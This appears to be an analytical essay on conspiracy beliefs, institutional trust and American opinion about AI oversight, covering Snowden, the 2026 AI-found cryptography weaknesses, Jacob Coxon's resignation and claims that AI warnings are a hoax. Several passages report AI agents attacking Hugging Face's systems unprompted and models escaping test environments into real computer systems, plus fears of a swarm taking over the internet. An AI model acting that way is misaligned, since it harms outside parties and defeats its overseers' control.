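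Readers of the article trusted a range of government institutions far less, whichever party they supported. In *Do I Think BLS Data are BS?*, the paper behind the summary, Einstein and Glick report that trust also fell in institutions "unconnected to the allegations". In their summary, they more cautiously describe the institutions as "directly and indirectly implicated". The difference matters for judging how far suspicion spreads. A reader who suspects the White House of faking statistics has some reason to trust other departments under the same president less, but a similar loss of trust in a local fire service would be harder to justify.

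Before asking about trust, the researchers also asked a random part of the sample whether they believed the accusation. In this group, reading the article did not reduce trust. People who answered the belief question after reading the specific accusation reported less belief in it than people who had not read it.

Einstein and Glick infer that the article does raise suspicion, but that being asked about it makes people stop and think, which reverses the effect. If so, a survey could not detect the rise in belief, because asking the question removes it. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the rebuttal persuaded people the figures were honest but the quarrel still lowered their opinion of government. People who have just rejected an accusation may also want to sound consistent when next asked about trust. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

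The order of questions can hide a loss of trust, so researchers studying the next surveillance leak should ask half the sample about trust before giving them a conspiracy questionnaire.

Welch's accusation was unsupported, whereas Snowden had documents. The experiment therefore shows the effect an allegation can have even alongside a good rebuttal, but not what happens when the allegation turns out to be true.

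### American opinion after Snowden

The June 2013 leak about NSA surveillance divided Americans rather than turning most of them against the agency. In Pew Research Center surveys, 49% said within days that the leak served the public interest and 44% said it harmed it, while 54% wanted the government to prosecute the leaker. Disapproval of the government's collection of phone and internet data rose modestly, from 47% in June to 53% the following January, even though President Obama had announced changes by then. The first survey came after the story broke, so these figures don't capture any change caused by the first headlines.

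Suspicion about the programme's purpose was much more common than opposition to it. In July 2013, 70% of respondents believed that the government was using the data for more than fighting terrorism, and 56% thought the courts were not setting adequate limits. A well-informed person should have agreed with the 70%, because Section 702 allows the NSA to collect foreign intelligence in general, including on governments and weapons programmes. Others may have been thinking of blackmail or the harassment of dissidents. The question did not separate the two groups, so the 70% should not be counted as conspiracy believers.

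Pew measured trust in the federal government before and after the leak. The share of Americans who trusted it always or most of the time fell from 26% in January 2013 to 19% in October, but the October survey took place during a government shutdown, which could by itself explain the drop. In the same survey, 54% had a favourable view of the NSA and 35% an unfavourable one, so the disclosures had not turned most Americans against the agency by then.

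By early 2015, 87% of adults had heard something about the surveillance programmes, and 25% of these said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". Of those who knew of the programmes, 34% had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, or about 30% of all adults. One such step was changing the privacy settings on social media, which hides posts from strangers but does little against an agency that can compel the company to hand them over.

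People also worried more about surveillance in general than about surveillance of themselves. While 52% said the programmes concerned them, only around four in ten were worried about the government monitoring their own searches, emails or mobile phones. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that people felt AI was a greater threat to society than to themselves.

In 2016, 49% of Americans lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to protect their data. This is limited evidence of how Snowden's disclosures affected trust, because hackers stole millions of government personnel records after those disclosures, and people can think an agency is careless with data without thinking it is dishonest.

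### Wikipedia readers and the fear of being watched

People's habits may differ from what they tell pollsters. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked directly at behaviour to see whether people had avoided reading about terrorism once they learned that the NSA might be watching. He used a list of words with which the Department of Homeland Security monitored social media to choose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014.

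His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In a simple form it is:

views(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·P(t) + error

Here t is the number of months from the start, D(t) is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, and P(t) is the number of months since June 2013. The number b is the original trend, c is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and d is the change in trend afterwards. If readers took no notice of Snowden, c and d should both be close to zero.

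Penney found that views of the articles, which had been rising before June 2013, dropped suddenly and then kept falling. The reported size of the immediate drop ranges from about 20% to nearly 30%, depending on the comparison. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same break, which makes a general decline in Wikipedia reading a less likely explanation.

The main objection to a causal reading is that other events in 2013 could have affected the trend. In April, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and many people presumably looked up terrorism. A burst of interest just before the break tilts the earlier trend upwards, so a return to normal looks like a sharp fall. The comparison articles don't remove this problem, because a bombing would not raise interest in them as much. Removing unusual months or articles helps, but researchers have to judge which ones are unusual.

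The service that supplied the counts left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which was growing quickly at the time. If people who read about terrorism switched to phones sooner than other readers, some of the missing readers had only changed devices. The data also don't show who stopped reading, since English Wikipedia has readers all over the world.

An economics paper by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, makes the causal reading more plausible. They found that after June 2013, Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Other events that year complicate this study too, but it used a different website and a different way of choosing sensitive subjects.

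Even if Snowden's disclosures caused the whole drop, it would not be evidence of conspiracy belief. A student who had just read about the surveillance in the newspapers might avoid an article on car bombs because she feared that a computer would misread her interest.

None of these studies shows that the disclosures raised conspiracy beliefs. Pew asked about particular programmes, not about whether people generally suspect plots, and Penney counted page views. The evidence that the disclosures lowered trust is better, but weaker than people tend to assume. Disapproval rose by only six points, and the larger fall in general trust coincided with a government shutdown.

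### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected algorithms. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and had been consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

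The security case for withholding the details is strong. A company can fix a programming error with an update, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics of the algorithms, so organisations have to replace them, which takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Until everyone has done so, publishing a method would help attackers more than defenders, and even naming an algorithm would show a rival where to look. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

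Secrecy about the research itself is harder to defend. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the agency had asked the two companies to halt this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. A later Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said Google had paused too. They said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant code-breaking findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian answered that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

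In a public statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended looking for weaknesses early, so that defenders have time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) had argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. The companies did not announce a pause, but if Reuters' sources are right, they had already privately stopped a kind of research they were defending, at the NSA's request.

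*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described how outsiders quickly tried to work out which algorithms the findings affected. One programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. To a cryptographer, it can mean that an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody can yet carry it out.

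Official messages added to the confusion. In a joint announcement on 2 December, the NSA and its partners said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day warned of "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) recounts. Both messages may be right, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers without the technical details could not check this.

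Conspiracy theories followed within days. *The ‘Broken’ Encryption Panic Is a Lie* (2026), published by Natural News, a website that promotes many such theories, dismissed the alarm as a deception. The site also advertised a video about an "Encryption PSYOP", meaning a psychological operation against the public. Meanwhile, a rumour spread on social media that an AI company had already cracked RSA-2048, a common encryption standard. Withholding the details made it harder to refute either the claim that the authorities had invented a danger or the claim that they were hiding a catastrophe.

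Soghoian raises a more reasonable suspicion when he asks whether the NSA already knew of these flaws and kept quiet in order to exploit them. The agency protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays unfixed. He notes that only people with access to classified information can say, but the question is fair, because Snowden's files showed that the agency had secretly put backdoors into hardware and standards. One would expect the agency to keep the findings secret whether it was protecting the public or its own access, so an outsider can infer very little about its motive from the secrecy.

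Nyhan's experiments suggest that the gaps in the companies' statement will make it less reassuring, but they don't suggest that it will make people more suspicious than silence would have. The jobs-figures experiment suggests that repeating the rumours next to official rebuttals could also reduce trust in other institutions, perhaps including NIST, the federal agency that sets civilian cryptography standards. These predictions come from experiments about a plane crash and an unemployment rate, and they may overstate the harm here, since Anthropic and OpenAI said openly that they were withholding information and gave a reason.

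The NSA was less open about the reported pause. It said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA's statement could be true even if it had, because an agency can halt one line of research without thinking it is slowing technology as a whole. But people who remember "not wittingly" will look for that kind of omission, and a document confirming the request would make the statement look like another evasion.

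The security reason for hiding the mathematics does not obviously apply to hiding the request. Confirming a pause would show a foreign government that the findings were worth pursuing, but the 2 December announcement had already shown that.

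## When warnings about AI are called a conspiracy

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were putting human survival at risk. Six days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said there was a conspiracy against AI. Suspicion about AI usually falls on governments and companies that might be misusing it, but in this dispute much of it fell on the people giving the warnings.

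### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his charge that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and keeps improving itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon was milder about Anthropic in an interview the next day with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to push companies into cutting corners. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

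On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction.

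Trump answered on 14 September in a string of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump compared the fears to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and that Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, agreed with Trump by phone that there was too much alarm.

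Trump was putting forward a conspiracy theory, not accusing anyone of believing one, though he didn't say who had agreed to what. A single plot against both AI and data centres would have to unite Amodei, whose company cannot operate without data centres, with people who don't want one built near their homes. Dow similarly complains in The Skeptic that Trump treated the call for limits as a hidden effort to help a foreign adversary, without evidence of one. If a slowdown would please China, that is a reason to argue against it, but it does not show that China or anyone else arranged the warnings.

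### Claims of a psychological operation

Other writers supplied details that Trump had left out. Natural News' *Exposing the AI Doom Psyop* (2026) called the warnings a "coordinated, funded, and carefully timed psychological operation" to capture AI regulation, and named Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Dragu's *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (2026) asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Critics of the AI industry made similar claims. Before Trump's posts, Stewartson's *AI could kill all humans!* (2026) had attributed "unrelenting psyops" to the companies that make chatbots.

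The question about global control has a factual basis. Amodei openly asks governments to coordinate worldwide and to check that everyone complies, and some safety proposals would require monitoring data centres. But he proposes controls on companies that develop the most advanced AI, and his essay does not support the further claim that the true aim is to control the general population.

A second Natural News article, *The AI Doom PSYOP Has Already Failed* (2026), says that the "same institutional voices" that lied about COVID are now warning about AI. This argument has the same structure as the one that infers an AI plot from the NSA's lies, but the link between the two cases is weaker. Coxon and Amodei did not run the public health response to COVID, so even a proven lie by a health agency would be little evidence about their honesty.

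The timing of the alarm persuaded others that it was orchestrated. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) relays an editorial from the website Issues & Insights, which argued that a story becomes a hot topic only when somebody is behind it, so the sudden panic "can't be organic". Yet the same editorial mentions similar warnings from Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier and from the heads of AI companies three years earlier. Those warnings had prominent people behind them but caused much less panic, so publicity alone does not explain why this one spread.

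Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, offers an explanation that does not involve an organiser. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent scientific results had dried by the time Coxon happened to strike the next one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown drew still more attention. Lambert's account is also hard to test, since he wrote it after the post had spread. But when many people issue similar warnings over several years, one may well catch on without a campaign.

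### Fear as marketing

Sceptics had long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". The accusation describes a conspiracy only if the companies profit from fear, spread it for that reason, and privately disbelieve their own warnings. If a company believes its warning and also benefits from it, it is only promoting itself.

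There is some evidence of the commercial interest. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions", which Landymore (2026) took to imply that AI could kill everyone. Quartz had interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei about AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for a technology they believe will transform the world. Selling through fear is also plausible, since Cox Media Group had advertised its supposed ability to listen through people's phones as creepy but great for marketing.

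But fear also harms these companies. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would hurt sales far more than a frightening advertisement could help them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House officials regarded AI's leaders as a political liability. The companies may not have foreseen the backlash, so it does not prove that they were sincere, but it does show that frightening people is less obviously profitable than their accusers assume.

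It is harder to tell whether the speakers believe their own warnings. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. His resignation is therefore better evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech. However, he still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if people think AI is extraordinarily powerful or fall if governments restrict it.

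There is also some private evidence, in emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded that almost certainly nobody could, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Altman had no AI product to advertise then. But he was seeking Musk's support, and Musk was well known for fearing AI, so the email may contain some salesmanship.

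A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Suppose someone thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would have a 60% chance of accepting such a delay and a cynical one 20%. Learning of the delay should raise their estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks six weeks is a small sacrifice for good publicity would put the two chances closer together and raise their estimate less.

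AI companies may profit from fear of AI, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Hugging Face, an outside victim, had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products. At least part of the warning therefore rests on more than the companies' own word, though these incidents don't establish that AI could kill everyone, which is a prediction about much stronger systems.

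To show a plot, someone would need evidence that executives privately considered the risk negligible and agreed to pretend otherwise. Internal messages could provide that evidence, and employees with grievances could leak them. People such as Coxon and Hubinger would have to be part of the plot, or else mistaken about technology they work on every day. So far, insiders who have leaked information or resigned have instead complained that their employers take the danger too lightly.

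### Rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says the large companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. He calls this "regulatory capture", the economists' term for regulation that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain, often by burdening newcomers more than established firms.

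Regulatory capture happens, but the danger that justifies the rules can still be real. In 2007 the American toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. Congress then required independent safety testing, which small toymakers said they could not afford, while Mattel won permission to use its own laboratories. Although the rules favoured a large company whose products had helped cause the problem, they addressed the real danger of lead poisoning.

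Sacks's argument about AI concerns fixed costs, which a company has to pay whatever its size. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 50%. Amodei's proposals of 30 November included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Sacks replied that big companies could absorb the costs but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models".

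That depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei's September plan is about frontier companies, those with the most advanced models. A law can exempt everyone else, as California's SB 53 largely does. That law, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up adapting a small model for dentists would not have to meet them. A company trying to join the leaders would still face the costs, so an exemption reduces Sacks's problem without removing it. His argument would become much stronger if lawmakers acted on another worry that VandeHei and Allen note among some safety advocates, about small models that anyone can download and alter.

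Anthropic's commercial interest is easiest to see in the debate over downloadable models. In July Sacks objected to treating Chinese open models, which anyone can download, as products of stolen intellectual property. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because American companies build on those models. Restricting them would remove cheap alternatives to Anthropic's products. Anthropic would benefit even if the accusation of theft were true, so legislators would have reason to ask someone else for evidence.

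The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes another version of the accusation, that the companies want an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit production because customers usually end up paying more. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can reasonably quote that sentence against him. But he published it under his own name, and a company that publicly asks the government for permission to coordinate is hard to describe as conspiring.

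Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Any company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so a little. But a company whose rivals don't follow loses its position, and the technology arrives at about the same time. Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone slow down. That is a coherent reason for wanting a law, but a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would give the same reason.

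Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the proposed rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies are not seeking them for profit. Sacks says the rules would entrench the companies, which would give them an ordinary motive for asking, but the same rules could not both ruin and entrench them.

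People and companies in the AI industry have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman published a memo asking for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may have supported different rules for different reasons. Either way, an industry that has funded campaigns both for and against regulation does not appear to be carrying out a single plan.

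A person can worry about regulatory capture and still think AI is dangerous. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, says Trump is foolish to think no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. That position does not depend on a secret agreement, because companies routinely ask for rules that suit them. Legislators can guard against this by checking who pays, who is exempt and who wrote the draft.

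### Funders and coordination

The accusation that comes closest to alleging a conspiracy is that a network of donors and activists planned the alarm. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The next month, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the ways to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Wang describes a network of political committees, philanthropies, research organisations and advocacy groups.

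Such a network exists, and much of it is public. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety and lists its grants on its website. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to ask whether a researcher or organisation praising Anthropic's proposals has received money from the same people. Some of the money is harder to trace because certain American non-profits, whether they support or oppose AI regulation, can legally campaign without naming their donors.

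The AI scientist Ben Goertzel (2026) makes the most specific case about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to this movement before he joined either company and chose his moment to go public with its help, rather than being an ordinary programmer who suddenly became afraid. He still grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", so his account differs from the claim that the warnings are fake.

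If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, some press accounts left out something readers should have known, but that doesn't show that anyone directed his resignation. A man who had feared AI for years would be more likely than his colleagues to quit over it, whether or not he had help with publicity. Giving up his shares doesn't settle the question either, because he might have left before they became his out of sincerity or on the advice of a publicist who wanted him to look sincere.

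Planning is also normal among people who expose wrongdoing. Snowden was in touch with journalists for months before the first story about the NSA, and he told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken his last job to collect evidence of its surveillance. By Goertzel's standard, he too had joined the organisation with his mind made up and then chosen his moment, yet the court order to Verizon was genuine. Snowden had documents, however, whereas Coxon was mostly making a prediction. Readers who cannot check a prediction have to rely more on the person making it, so Coxon's background matters more than Snowden's did.

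A secret plot would require more than shared friends and funding. The participants would have to agree secretly on who would say what and when, and conceal their aim. Messages in which a funder told Coxon when to resign would prove part of this, and messages in which funders admitted that they had invented the danger would prove the rest. The documented aim is public. The title of Amodei's essay echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July, six weeks before Coxon's post.

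### The same test for claims against the industry

An opposite example from Dow is the basic-income plot, the theory that companies build AI to make people dependent on regular payments from the state. It also begins with facts. AI companies say openly that their systems will do work that people now do, and Altman helped fund a study that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years.

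The theory treats a possible result as a purpose, as the marketing accusation does when it concludes that companies spread fear because they may gain from it. Companies have enough reason to build software that does a clerk's work more cheaply because employers will pay for it. Altman may be interested in basic income as a remedy for a problem he expects to help cause. A critic could find that irresponsible, or suspect him of trying to make job losses easier for voters to accept, without believing that he wants people to be dependent.

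The alleged plan would also be strange for these companies. People would depend on the government for their payments, and the government would probably have to tax the companies to fund them. Rival firms would need to have agreed that the plan was worth more to them than keeping that money. They would also need some assurance that future governments would adopt a policy the United States has never had at the national level. Dow's main objection is that believers treat the plot as the only explanation for AI's development. Public support for basic income is not evidence of the plot, though a memo setting out dependence as the goal would be.

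More limited suspicions about the industry do better on the same test. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful unreleased models are no longer safe to release. Outsiders therefore have good reason to suspect that the companies know things about these systems that the public does not. That suspicion could be true without any shared plan to harm anyone, and independent evaluators could check it.

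### What the label does

People on every side of this dispute accuse the others of conspiracies or conspiracy theories, presumably because they expect the words to discredit a claim. The psychologist Michael Wood tested whether they do in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In his first experiment, 150 people rated various historical and speculative theories as no less likely when they were called "conspiracy theories" than when they were called "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article about an invented political scandal. The article called the claims either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories", and again the label made no significant difference.

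Wood had expected the label to reduce belief. He suggested that films and television may have given conspiracy theories a romantic image, or that people now use the term for any talk of political intrigue. With 75 people in each group, his first experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. The second could usually have detected an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, if the groups were equal in size. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a slight one remains possible.

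In *Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief in alternative narratives?* (2022), Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton also found little sign that the label lowered belief. Instead, people were more willing to apply it to claims they already disbelieved. A hostile label may therefore do more to show the speaker's opinion than to change the listener's.

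The label could still discourage people from speaking. In *Stigmatized beliefs* (2018), Anthony Lantian and colleagues asked people in France to write in support of conspiracy theories about the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting or to criticise them. Those who wrote in support expected others to judge them more harshly. An engineer who suspects that her employer is hiding a dangerous test result might likewise keep quiet for fear of sounding like a conspiracy theorist, even if she still believes it. Wood's experiments would not detect this, because they measured what people believed and not what they were willing to say.

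None of these experiments tested what Trump did. Wood compared two descriptions of the same allegation, in material with no famous speaker. Trump called a prediction a hoax and accused people of conspiring, and many of his readers already trusted or distrusted him strongly. Einstein and Glick's experiment with the jobs figures is closer because a public figure's accusation lowered trust in government despite a rebuttal. If accusations about AI have the same effect, Trump's posts could lower trust in organisations such as METR even among people who don't believe in the conspiracy.

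## Whether suspicion raises or lowers support for AI oversight

Suspicion could strengthen one attitude toward AI oversight and weaken another. A person can want the law to require safety tests for AI, distrust the agency that would run them, and disbelieve the agency when it says a particular model passed. Polls on AI oversight mostly measure support for rules in general, rather than trust in a named body to apply them or acceptance of its particular decisions.

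### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax" posts. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation.

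Few people wanted to abandon the technology. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

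The 73% figure is easy to misread because people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred might reasonably be very concerned. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked about likelihood separately, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 25% said the same about an alien invasion, so people may not choose such answers carefully.

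Differences in wording also make the polls hard to compare. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. Quinnipiac's figure seven months later was 32 points higher, but concern did not necessarily rise that much. People can more easily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that a technology "will cause" extinction. YouGov also surveyed people online, whereas Quinnipiac normally interviews them by phone.

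Questions that pollsters repeated in the same words are better evidence of change. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share expecting AI to hurt society more than help it rose from 44% to 52% in a year. AP-NORC conducted the survey's 1,036 interviews between 29 July and 10 August, before Coxon resigned. So most of the increase in pessimism came before the September dispute, though the dispute may have changed what people feared most.

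Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Zhao and colleagues combined human and AI plots into a single score, so it could not show such a difference.

### The gap between liberals and conservatives

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

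The two measurements were taken three years apart, so they can't show whether this change came before or after Trump's posts. In between, Trump returned to office and AI became far more capable, and either could have worried liberals more than conservatives. YouGov's survey of February and March had already found a gap of 46% to 37% between the parties, months before Trump called the danger a hoax. That survey asked about any technology and compared parties instead of ideologies, so subtracting its gap from the later one wouldn't show what changed in September.

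Two other September polls show how far the parties differ. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September on how serious AI's risks are. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) summarises a CNN poll, released on 24 September, on whether the federal government has done enough to regulate AI. The last two rows of the table come from the February–March survey.

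| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | – | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| The government has not done enough to regulate AI (The Yeshiva World) | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | – | 37% |
| Trust the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly (YouGov) | 29% | – | 50% |

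Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious, but nearly two-thirds of Republicans still thought the government had regulated AI too little. Either many of them disagreed with Trump, or they wanted regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs.

### Wanting rules without trusting anyone to apply them

Americans wanted rules for AI and distrusted the likely rule-makers long before 2026. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, 82% of whom thought AI or robots needed careful management. Each respondent also rated their confidence in five bodies, chosen at random from a list of 15, to manage AI in the public's interest. Only 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41% for technology companies in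 general, although respondents rated Facebook far below every other body. No body had the confidence of a majority.

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about 13 problems that AI might cause or worsen. Respondents rated surveillance, data privacy, cyberattacks and digital manipulation among the most likely to affect many people and the most important to manage. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 76% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, but the question covered all technology, not just AI. Like the conspiracy questionnaires, it also didn't separate what people knew from what they suspected.

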